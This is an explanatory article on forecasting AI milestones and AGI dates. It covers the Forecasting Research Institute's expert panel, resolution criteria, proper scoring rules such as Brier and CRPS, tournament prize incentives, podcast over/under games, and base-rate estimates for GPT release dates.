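# Forecasting AI milestones and AGI dates with panels and forecasting games

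## What do AI forecasting panels predict, and who sits on them?

AI forecasting means making numerical predictions about artificial intelligence, such as the chance that a company releases a particular model by a particular day, next December's best score on a difficult test, or the year in which machines match people at most intellectual work. A forecasting panel is a group of people who answer the same forecasting questions, which lets its organisers compare the answers, combine them, and check them once the outcomes are known. Some organisers invite specialists or people who have forecast well on other subjects, while several websites let anyone take part.

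Many panel forecasts are about milestones, which are dated, checkable events or levels in AI development, such as a model release, a company's revenue for the year or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). Anyone can score these forecasts once the date has passed, usually within a year or two of when they were made. Panels also predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that does most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive. Those forecasts cannot be scored yet because AGI has not arrived by any definition that forecasters share.

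*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes both sorts of question. It reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group, ran in April and May 2026. The institute asked respondents, among other things, what "time horizon" AI models would reach by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models, measures it on software tasks. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

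A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. In December 2025 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. Four months later the best 80% horizon of any model was still 1.5 hours. The median expert on the institute's panel expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a forecast that can be checked against METR's published figures soon after New Year. In the same session the panelists also forecast when AGI would arrive, a question that could remain unresolved until 2100.

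### From a vague claim to a question

Two people can agree that the next GPT is coming soon and expect quite different things, so whoever writes the forecasting question has to decide what the claim means.

A question writer who wants to ask whether OpenAI will release "the next GPT" soon must first define which model counts. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, and it is unclear whether either qualifies or whether the model needs a new whole number. Suppose the writer chooses GPT-7, with or without a suffix. The writer must then specify who needs access, since a model can exist inside the company for months and then go to a few selected testers before any customer sees it. The writer chooses paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States, names OpenAI's website as the source that will settle the question, and replaces "soon" with a closing date. The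 question becomes, "Will OpenAI make a model named GPT-7, with or without a suffix, available to paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States by 30 June 2027, according to its website?"

These written rules are the resolution criteria, and a question "resolves" when somebody applies them. Precise rules can exclude events that fit the spirit of the original claim. For example, if OpenAI drops its numbering and sells a far stronger model under another name, the question resolves "no", although the person who made the claim would feel vindicated.

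Real criteria are longer, because writers try to foresee what could go wrong with the source. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the launch paper of the institute's panel, gives a good example. One question asks for the highest score of any AI model on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. The best score when the question was written was 19%. Epoch AI, the research group behind the benchmark, supplies the score that settles the question, and a member of the institute's staff confirms it. Only the three original difficulty tiers count, even if Epoch adds harder ones. If Epoch alters the problems, the institute pays for a test on the April 2025 version. If nobody has published scores for a year, perhaps because models already solve more than 90% of the problems, the institute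 decides with at least three outside specialists. If models have trained on the problems, the institute may adjust or disqualify the score.

Even so, Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. It then reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, which is a different quantity. A forecaster who answers 20% for "rapid" expects a fifth of the panel to choose it, but may be quite sure that the other four-fifths will be right. The institute revised both its post *Introducing LEAP* and the paper after readers of the post pointed out the error.

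### Probabilities, medians and intervals

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a single probability. A forecaster who says 70% is claiming that about seven in ten of the events they rate at 70% will happen.

Panels commonly ask for three numbers when forecasting a quantity or a date: the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. The forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median, and sees a one-in-four chance that it falls below the 25th percentile and the same chance that it falls above the 75th. The interval between the 25th and 75th percentiles therefore covers half of the forecaster's probability, so even a well-calibrated forecaster will see about half of outcomes fall outside such intervals.

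AGI dates need an extra step, since the event may never come. In the spring 2026 survey the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those years are a conditional forecast: they apply only in the worlds where AGI comes this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a chance of about 40% by 2050. Even odds overall come only where the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough. "The median expert" is not a person: the institute takes the middle answer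 to each part separately, and perhaps nobody on the panel holds the whole set.)

A panel's spread also reflects both experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them, and a headline median shows neither. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median expert said 18%. The middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, which shows how much they disagreed. The typical expert's own interval ran from 9% to 28%, which shows how uncertain individual experts were. The two ranges are similar only by coincidence. When Murphy and colleagues pooled every expert's full distribution into one, its middle half ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Across all questions of this type, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between them for 51%.

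### Who answers, and why they would try

According to Murphy and colleagues, most earlier surveys of AI experts went to researchers who had published at leading machine learning or computer science conferences. These researchers know the technology firsthand, but few have practice at forecasting, and the surveyors mostly paid them the same whether they turned out right or wrong. Surveyors usually summarize the responses by their median.

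Superforecasters are people with a top accuracy record in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who either finished in the top 2% in some year of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015, or have an outstanding record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Panel organisers recruit from a list kept by a company called Good Judgment Inc. Superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, which is good evidence of forecasting skill, but not of skill at forecasting AI.

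Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. Users enter a probability or a distribution and can revise it while the question is open. The site scores them on accuracy, and some of its tournaments also offer prize money. It combines all users' forecasts into a "community prediction". Sarma and colleagues report, citing the site itself, that it has been well calibrated on resolved questions, meaning that events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. However, users choose to take part, and people who enjoy forecasting technology may think about it differently from others.

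An open survey takes less work for participants, who fill in a form with fixed questions by a closing date, usually only once. The organisers commonly publish the median or average answer and rank participants when the questions resolve, with a high rank as the main reward.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out, say, one dollar if an event happens. If the contract costs 30 cents, the market's probability is about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects to get back 50 cents for every 30 she spends, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Trading combines people's forecasts into a single price, and traders who are right take money from those who are wrong. On markets such as Manifold, prices move within hours of a model release, while an annual survey has to wait for its next round.

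The mechanism works less well for distant dates because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, traders' money stays locked up until the question resolves. Suppose a contract pays a dollar in twenty years if the event happens, and the market pays no interest. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar due then is worth about 46 cents today, so even a trader certain of the event would not pay more, and an outsider would misread the price as a 46% chance. Few people trade such contracts, and a wealthy participant with a stake in AI companies could move the price to shift opinion.

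### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute asks several of these groups the same questions through its panel, LEAP. It started in June 2025 and plans to run a survey roughly every month for at least three years, into 2028. Most earlier surveys measured opinion only once, but LEAP returns to the same people and will repeat some of its questions. The panel had this makeup in the first three surveys, or "waves":

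| Group | Members | How the institute recruited them | Pay per survey | Median time per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | Invitations from lists of prominent people, plus referrals | $166.67 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Invitations through Good Judgment Inc. | $83.33 | 90 minutes |
| American public | about 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in its earlier studies | $8 | 29 minutes |

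The 339 experts each completed at least one of the three surveys. They were 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute sought people a policymaker would be likely to consult: heavily cited researchers, people who wrote the top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading models and think tank staff. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

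The lists held about 4,000 names, and most of those people never took part. Those who did were not a random sample. Experts with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, while employees of the top AI labs made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to restore the original proportions and find that their main results barely change. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting corrects only for differences that somebody has measured. It can't correct for the absence of experts who ignored the invitation because they think AI forecasts are worthless, if there were any.

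Each survey has five or six forecasting questions, with background data and resolution criteria, and panelists write out their reasons. In addition to the flat fee, the institute offers prizes for accuracy and for the best-written reasons. It measures accuracy with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters expect their best score when they state their true beliefs. The institute resolves questions from public data or commissioned research where it can. Where no data exist, it plans to have the panelists estimate the true value on the resolution date and to use their collective estimate, which is a weaker check because the panel is then judging its own forecasts.

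The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Some panelists drop out or skip a month, but 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the eighth, in spring 2026, which is enough to follow how individuals change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's reports cover a wide range of subjects. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the use of AI in building AI, along with company valuations and hiring. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated, among other things, when a major government would restrict a model's release. The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 with the same three groups, relied on conditional forecasts. In *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*,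 the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### Why near-term questions carry the evidence

A forecast for 2050 is of little use to a reader in 2026 without some reason to trust the forecaster. Sarma and colleagues argue that on AGI no such reason can come from a track record. (By RAND's own account language models drafted most of the review, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it. The argument is simple enough to judge without leaning on its authorship.)

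Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities, so checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes. AGI is a single event that has not occurred, and most older predictions of it were too informal to score. So neither AI researchers nor superforecasters have a calibration record on it, and they cannot get one in advance. Sarma and colleagues propose measuring accuracy on intermediate questions with clear resolution criteria, in frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months ahead, and then giving more weight to the people who do well. Their precedent is the IARPA tournament, which identified forecasters who kept beating the rest. The six-to-24-month window makes sense because forecasters can build a record within a few years, and the answers are not already in the news when they forecast.

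Accuracy on next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence of accuracy about AGI. Sarma and colleagues concede that a forecaster may be well calibrated on benchmarks and badly wrong about AGI, and they say that whether short-term track records carry over to long-term forecasts is an open problem. LEAP mixes early and late resolution dates partly to study this. As its early questions resolve, the institute can see whether its most accurate panelists disagree with the other panelists about the 2030s and 2040s. That comparison is useful, but accurate milestone forecasts don't establish that a panelist is right about AGI.

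## How is a forecasting game played and scored?

In a forecasting game, several players give probabilities on the same fixed questions, compare their answers and often argue about them. A rule announced at the start determines their scores once the outcomes are known. This format limits copying, reinterpreting the question afterwards and misreporting forecasts to win a prize, all of which make a track record on milestones weaker evidence of skill.

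### The order of play

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are playing, and the question is whether a certain company will release its next model by 30 September. (The players are imaginary, and so are their numbers.)

The organisers settle the wording before anyone answers. Otherwise, players who disagree about what counts as a release will only find out when the question is resolved and their scores depend on the answer. Metaculus publishes most new questions in its Metaculus Cup, a four-month tournament with $5,000 in prizes, three days before they open so that forecasters can prepare and give feedback.

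Each player then writes down a probability in private, which prevents copying. A copied forecast doesn't improve the group's average, and it gives the copier a record she hasn't earned. Metaculus hides its community prediction for part of the time because that prediction is usually good, and anyone who copied it throughout would score well. Writing forecasts in private also stops outspoken players from swaying quieter ones. If Chloe opens by announcing that the release is almost certain, Ben might raise his forecast from 0.40 to 0.60 before he shares it.

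The players reveal their answers at the same time. Ana gives 0.72, Ben 0.40 and Chloe 0.95. If they took turns, the last player could choose a number just above or below someone else's. Using numbers also lets the players see disagreements they would miss in words, since Ana and Chloe might both have said that they expected the model in September.

Then the players argue. Ben may tell the others that the company usually lets outside testers in a month before a launch and hasn't done so yet. Without this step, the scores would partly measure who happened to read which article. The most confident player may sway the others, so careful organisers have the players revise their answers in private too. They keep both the original and revised answers so they can tell whether the argument made the forecasts more accurate or only more similar.

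After 30 September, someone with no stake in the result checks the named source and resolves the question, because a player resolving her own question is likely to find reasons for the answer she gave. The organisers then apply the scoring formula they announced before the first answer, because after the outcome is known they could easily choose a formula that favours a particular player.

### Scoring one round

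The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the player gave to what happened. It is zero for a player who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else, so a higher score is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, traces both scores to papers from 1950 and 1952.

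| Player | Probability | Brier, model released | Brier, not released | Log, model released | Log, not released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.518 | −0.33 | −1.27 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Chloe | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | −0.05 | −3.00 |

Brier scores from different sources are directly comparable only if they use the same convention. *RCProb* (2026), a machine learning paper, adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which for a two-way question gives exactly twice the figures above. Ana's 0.078 would become 0.157 for the same forecast.

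Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens that a player thought nearly impossible. Suppose one player gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, although the first player thought the event ten times as likely. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A player who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1, which a few good forecasts can offset, and a log score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Metaculus uses log scores for this reason, since one of its aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences.

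Metaculus converts the log score into two other scores because users found it confusing that a log score on a yes-no question can never be positive, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The Peer score compares the forecast with other players' forecasts on the same question, which allows for the question's difficulty. In the round above, Ana's log score beats the average of the other two players' scores by 0.16 if the model comes out and by 0.48 if it doesn't, though she doesn't have the best score in either case.

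When players can revise their forecasts, the game needs a rule for which ones count. If only the last forecast counted, everyone would wait until the answer was known. The Metaculus Cup instead averages scores over time. If Ben gives the model's release a probability of 0.40 for 60 days and 0.90 for the last 30, and the model comes out, his time-averaged Brier score is 0.243, mostly from the first 60 days. Another solution is to score the forecast in place at a fixed moment. The Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (exmateriae, 2025) opened on 22 August 2025, was to close in 2029, and had a "spot scoring time" four days after it opened.

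### Why an honest answer scores best

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if a player can get the best expected score only by reporting their true belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives this definition formally, and a few lines of algebra show that the Brier rule meets it.

Let q be the probability that Ana believes and p the one she writes down. She thinks the event will happen with probability q, in which case her score is (1 − p)², and fail to happen with probability 1 − q, in which case it is p². Her expected score is therefore

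q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change q(1 − q), which reflects her own uncertainty about the event. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so she expects the lowest score if she reports exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.72 and reports that, she expects a score of 0.202. If she reported 0.95 to sound decisive, she would expect 0.254.

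A more obvious rule, scoring the plain distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, fails this test. Ana's expected score would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is a straight line in p. For any belief q above one half, it is lowest at p = 1. With a belief of 0.72, she expects 0.403 if she reports it honestly and 0.28 if she claims certainty. A sensible player would therefore always round up to 1 or down to 0, and the organisers would not learn how confident players were. The log rule is proper, like Brier's, because the expected score q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) peaks at p = q.

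### Live games and the over/under

Live shows are quicker than written tournaments and let the audience hear the players' reasons, but they usually leave out private answers and often probabilities as well. In an over/under game, the host reads out an event and a probability, called the line. Each player says "over" if they think the event is more likely than the line and "under" if they think it is less likely.

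The Newcomer Podcast's *Fear-Mongering & Forecasting* (2024) records a full game about AI. The journalist Eric Newcomer and the startup founders Max Child and James Wilsterman took sides on ten events that might happen by the end of 2025. Wilsterman had ChatGPT and Claude generate the events and the lines. The chatbots put 50% on OpenAI releasing a GPT-5 with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 40% on a US state approving unsupervised Tesla cars, and 50% on a binding international AI treaty. One line was about a "unified benchmark for AI reasoning" that none of the three had heard of. They searched for it during the recording and concluded that Claude had probably made it up, but kept the line in the game.

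The players answered aloud in turn and could not switch after saying "over" or "under". Newcomer said "over" on large companies replacing middle managers with AI, realised that he had argued for the under, and asked to change, but the others refused.

An over/under game records very little of what a player thinks. On a line about AI chips in phones, one player said he would go over at 10% and under at 75%, so his probability was somewhere in between. The game recorded only "under" at 75%, the same entry as for someone who thought the event impossible. It doesn't record reasons either. Newcomer took the under on GPT-5 because he doubted that OpenAI would use the name, though he was fairly optimistic about the parameter count. OpenAI did use the name, in August 2025, but the players ruled that the prediction had failed because it also depended on the parameter count. Newcomer therefore won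 the bet even though his stated reason was wrong.

The players put off choosing a scoring rule until after they had made their bets. In the Newcomer Podcast's *Cerebral Valley* (2025), which checked the bets seven months later, Wilsterman had ChatGPT devise a formula similar to the Brier score. The formula ranked Wilsterman first, Newcomer second and Child last. A real Brier score requires a probability from each player, and none of them had given one.

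In the Newcomer Podcast's *AI Predicts Its Own Rise (and Fall)* (2025), the final scores came out in the opposite order: Child 1.6, Newcomer 0.7 and Wilsterman −0.2. The players had ruled that none of the ten events happened. They didn't explain the formula, but a simple rule reproduces all three totals. Under that rule, an "under" earns the line and an "over" loses it, so an under at 70% is worth 0.70. These are the profits and losses from selling or buying a one-dollar contract at that price. Players do best by picking the side they believe in, but a slight doubt scores the same as a firm "no".

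The episode came out on 10 November, seven weeks before the players' agreed deadline. The players themselves decided that a film shown in Turkey did not count as the first AI-made feature in cinemas, an event with a line of 25%. If they had counted it, the same rule would have given Newcomer 1.7 and Child 0.6, and Newcomer would have won the game. Every player also scored 0.65 for going under on the benchmark that doesn't exist.

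The chatbots are the only participants that gave probabilities, so only they can receive a proper score. Their probabilities average a Brier score of 0.239, hardly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

The wish to entertain also affects players' answers. In the next round, one player complained that 60% was too high for a large fine under the EU's AI law but took the over anyway, because he felt that he should live a little. The AI Collective planned a similar game for *2026 AI Predictions*, an online event. Three panelists would bet against prices from Kalshi, a regulated exchange for contracts on future events. Traders' prices are harder to beat than a chatbot's guesses. One question was whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. OpenAI could announce AGI, or decline to, for commercial reasons, so even a clear result would reveal little about the technology.

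Other live formats have no lines. In *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026, today at 4pm PT*, the software developer Willison (2026) recalls predicting the next one, three and six years of AI on a podcast in 2025 and judges that he "did very badly". His verdict is frank, but nobody could compare it with another player's score. Live shows could easily fix most of this by having each player write a number on a card before anyone speaks.

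### Scoring dates and quantities

A player who forecasts a date or a benchmark score gives a range or a whole distribution. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated ranges. *Gradient-Boosted Mixture Regression Models for Postprocessing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) uses coverage and the other standard measure, width, which is the distance between a range's ends. A player is overconfident if their ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile cover a fifth of the outcomes instead of half.

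Coverage alone is easy to game. Ben could reach 50% coverage without knowing anything by giving extremely wide intervals on half of the questions and extremely narrow ones on the other half. Organisers therefore need a rule that scores the whole distribution.

The log score doesn't do this, because it depends only on the probability at the point where the outcome fell. *Scoring Rules*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the problem by comparing two forecasts of the goals in a football match. Both give the actual result the same probability, so they get the same log score, even though one puts a good deal of probability on results that were far off.

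Release dates raise the same difficulty. Suppose Ana and Ben forecast which quarter of 2027 a model will be released in. Both give 40% to the second quarter, which turns out to be right. Ana splits the remaining 60% evenly between the first and third quarters, while Ben puts all of it on the fourth. They get the same log score, even though Ana's forecast was closer.

The ranked probability score captures this by using cumulative probabilities. For each quarter, it takes the player's probability that the model will have appeared by then, subtracts 1 if it had appeared and 0 if it hadn't, and squares the difference. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. Ana's cumulative probabilities are 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1, and the true values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so she scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Ben's are 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, so he scores 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. *Strictly proper scoring rules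 for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) presents this as a first example of a proper rule that accounts for how close answers are to each other.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the idea to dates and quantities that can take any value. Let F(x) be the player's probability that the outcome is x or less, and let y be the actual outcome. The CRPS is the area under F(x)² for values of x below y, plus the area under (F(x) − 1)² for values from y upwards. The score is in the units of the question, such as months or percentage points.

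Suppose Ana spreads her probability evenly over the 12 months of a year, while Chloe names the middle of the year with complete certainty. If the model appears exactly then, Ana's CRPS is 1 month and Chloe's is 0. If it appears on the last day, Ana's is 4 months and Chloe's is 6, because the CRPS for a single certain date is the time between that date and the actual one. If every day of the year is equally likely, Ana's expected CRPS is 2 months and Chloe's is 3. Like the Brier rule, the CRPS is strictly proper, so players gain nothing in expectation by pretending to know the date.

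### Calibration and informativeness

To check a player's calibration, the organisers group their forecasts by probability, such as all those around 70%, and calculate the share of each group that came true.

Forecasters can pass this check and still be useless. Suppose 25 questions resolve and six of the events happen, a base rate of 24%. Ben answered 24% to every question. He is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't distinguish the six events that happened from the 19 that didn't. Ana answered 80% on five questions, of which four came true, and 10% on the other 20, of which two came true. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would help someone decide what to prepare for. *RCProb* notes that uninformative probabilities from computer models can also have a small calibration error, so a calibration measure needs a proper score beside it.

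*PredictaBoard* (2025), a paper on predicting where language models fail, notes that someone who always states the base rate q will have an average Brier score of q(1 − q). For Ben that is 0.182. Ana's average is lower, at 0.104.

*Proper Calibeating* (2026) uses a standard decomposition to split the Brier score into a calibration part and a refinement part, and extends the split to every proper rule. The calibration part is the average squared gap between a player's forecast and how often the events given that forecast happened. The refinement part measures how far those frequencies are from the individual outcomes, and it is small when a player has separated the events that happen from those that don't. Ben and Ana both score zero on calibration, so the gap between their scores comes entirely from refinement.

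Suppose Chloe picks out the same five questions as Ana but says 95% where Ana said 80%. Her overconfidence adds 0.0045 to her average score, bringing it to 0.109. That is still far better than Ben's score, even though his calibration is perfect. So a calibration chart alone is a poor reason to prefer a forecaster's judgement.

Ben's method also requires him to know the base rate beforehand, which can be hard in AI. The chatbots' lines in the Newcomer game implied that between four and five of the ten events would happen, but by the players' count, none did.

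### How little a year of AI can test

Calibration checks and average scores need many questions, and a year of AI developments provides few. The State of AI Report, an annual investor-run review, ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the next 12 months. It has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is one of the longer public records in the field, yet it averages fewer than nine forecasts a year. The report grades its own predictions, and they include no probabilities to score.

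The number of questions needed depends on what the organisers want to find out. Suppose the three players meet a long series of unrelated questions like the one about the September release, always give the same answers, and the true chance is always 80%. Ana's 0.72 is then the best forecast of the three. By the usual standard of two standard errors, about 11 questions would normally be enough to show that she is better than Ben. Showing that she is better than Chloe would take more than 500, because Chloe scores better on four questions in five and loses that lead on the fifth. Within a year or two, organisers can use a game to identify a player who is badly wrong, but not to tell a good forecaster from a mildly overconfident one.

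That calculation assumed that the questions were unrelated, but questions about AI are closely related. Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI, scores its writer's answers to an 11-question survey about 2025. Five questions were about benchmarks, four about the risk categories that OpenAI uses, one about revenue and one about public attention. A single unexpectedly strong model could raise all five benchmark scores together. A player who expected fast progress would then get credit for five correct forecasts that all rest on one correct judgment.

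By a textbook formula, n questions that all have a correlation of r with each other carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For five questions with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. The 0.6 is a guess for illustration, since nobody can measure the correlation well from so few questions. Adding more benchmarks barely helps, because even with 100 questions at the same correlation the figure is below 1.7. Asking about different things, such as revenue, regulation and chip supply, helps much more. The writer at Planned Obsolescence was somewhat too bullish about the benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue, and five more benchmark questions would not have revealed the error about revenue.

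After all ten lines failed to come true, the Newcomer players adopted "nothing ever happens" as a motto for the next round and leaned towards the under. That was a broad lesson to draw from a small sample. Most of the ten lines required an institution or a company to do something dramatic within about a year, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of questions.

### What prizes do to honest answers

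The proof that honest forecasting is the best strategy assumes that players want to maximize their expected score. It doesn't apply to most games, because they reward the best rank instead.

If the only prize goes to the best score on the September question, Ana cannot win by stating her true belief of 0.72, because Chloe scores best if the model comes out and Ben scores best if it doesn't. If Ana writes 0.96 instead, just above Chloe's forecast, she wins if the model comes out, which she considers 72% likely. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.202 to 0.259, but the prize doesn't depend on her expected score.

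Witkowski and colleagues work through a similar case with two players whose beliefs are 0.8 and 0.9, and they also cite a real one. In 2017 the data science platform Kaggle ran a contest to forecast American college basketball games, with prizes for the top five. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, later explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. He played well under the rules, but the organisers received forecasts designed to beat other people's forecasts, and Landgraf put effort into studying his rivals that he could have put into studying basketball.

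In a post on the incentives of forecasting platforms, Sempere and a co-author note that the distortion is greater when a tournament has fewer questions. An exaggerator needs only one lucky outcome to win a one-question tournament, but luck mostly evens out over 200 questions. However, *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) constructs a case in which players have no stable way of playing that is even roughly truthful, no matter how many events there are. Weak players have the clearest reason to exaggerate, because gambling is their best hope of finishing first, but Ana's case shows that a good forecaster can have a reason too. AI games are close to the worst case because their questions are few and correlated.

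Titles encourage risk-taking, as cash prizes do. In the original tournament, superforecasters received a paid trip to a conference, so a player just below the top 2% had a reason to take risks, though the benefit was small because there were many questions.

The cleanest remedy is to pay every player according to a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues observe that organisers rarely do this outside laboratories, since one large prize attracts more attention and means fewer payments. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* describes a compromise in which players share the prize pool according to their scores. In its example, five forecasters compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. One earns a Peer score of +40 on every question, for a total of 1,200. Another is equally good but joins halfway and totals 600. A third always gets +10 and totals 300, while the other two finish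 below zero. Metaculus expects that the top forecaster will now take 90% or more of the money far less often than before. In *New Tournament Scoring*, Sylvain explains that the designers wanted to reward the best players and still give others a reason to take part.

Sharing the prize makes second place worth having, so players gain less by gambling, but it doesn't make honesty strictly optimal. Witkowski and colleagues show that dividing each player's score by everyone's total distorts the incentives again, because the total depends on the outcome and players do better by leaning towards the less likely outcome. They also prove that no contest with a single winner can give players a strict incentive to be truthful if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine who wins. There are infinitely many possible forecasts but only a few possible winners, so some dishonest forecasts must do just as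 well as the honest one.

Their own solution is a lottery. Each player starts with an equal chance of winning, which then rises or falls depending on how far the player's score is above or below the average of the others. In the September question, Ana, Ben and Chloe would have chances of about 37%, 23% and 41% if the model comes out, and 34%, 52% and 15% if it doesn't. Ana can't improve her overall chance by exaggerating, because she can now affect it only through her own expected score. However, a poor forecaster often wins, which players may find hard to accept.

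For longer contests, Witkowski and colleagues propose running one such lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But players have an incentive to report their true beliefs only if they regard the questions as independent, meaning that learning the answer to one wouldn't change their forecasts for the others. Questions about five benchmarks don't meet that condition if the scores all depend on the same few models.

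## How do forecasters predict the next model release?

Forecasters usually start with the time between a company's earlier models, then adjust as news arrives, such as an announcement, a leaked name in a software update, an unnamed model on a public testing site or a safety review. Past gaps are most of the evidence an outsider has a year before a release, but they hardly matter in the last few weeks.

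### The base rate for GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about 29 months later. A forecaster who knew only that gap could estimate the wait for GPT-6 by assuming a constant hazard. This means that in every month that begins without a release, the chance of one is the same. If the average wait is m months, the chance of a release within t months is

1 − e^(−t/m).

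With m = 29 and t = 13, that comes to 36%. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, just under 13 months after GPT-5, so by this estimate its release was early but not surprising.

A single gap between releases is weak evidence for a forecast. OpenAI's earlier models in the series came out in June 2018, February 2019 and May 2020. The average of all four gaps up to GPT-5 is 21.5 months, which raises the estimated chance of a release within 13 months to 45%. The choice of which releases to count can change the forecast more than any refinement of the formula. A forecaster who counted every flagship model, whatever its number, would expect a much shorter wait, since GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5 by only four months.

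The constant hazard also makes a new model as likely in the month after a launch as a year later, which is hard to believe when models take many months to train and test. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, tested the assumption on events that traders had bet on at Polymarket, a large prediction market. A constant hazard fitted badly across 57 regulatory, military and corporate events since 2024. It fitted acceptably for the 22 formal regulatory decisions alone, so much of the misfit probably came from mixing fast and slow kinds of event. The study didn't test model releases separately. For those, a hazard that starts low and rises seems more sensible, though four gaps are too few to estimate its shape.

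### What Metaculus users expected

The Metaculus question on GPT-6 had only 15 to 17 forecasters by September 2025. Their median that month was 6 May 2027 in one copy of the forecast and 27 May in another. The constant-hazard formula, started in mid-September with GPT-6 still unreleased, gives a median in mid-May 2027, between those two dates.

But the forecasters were much more confident than the formula. Alongside the 6 May median, Metaculus showed an unlabelled range from 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028. The site's ranges normally cover the middle half of the probability. The formula's middle half runs from May 2026 to January 2029. If the rollout on 3 September 2026 counts as the release, it came ten weeks before the forecasters' range began, so they had given a release that early less than a 25% chance. The formula gave it about 33%. The formula did better on this question partly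 because it puts a high probability on the months straight after a launch, which is its least plausible feature.

By October, the median forecast on exmateriae's question was 9 March 2027, at least eight weeks earlier than in September, and the range began on 26 September 2026. The question had 16 forecasters, so one or two people changing their minds can cause a shift like this.

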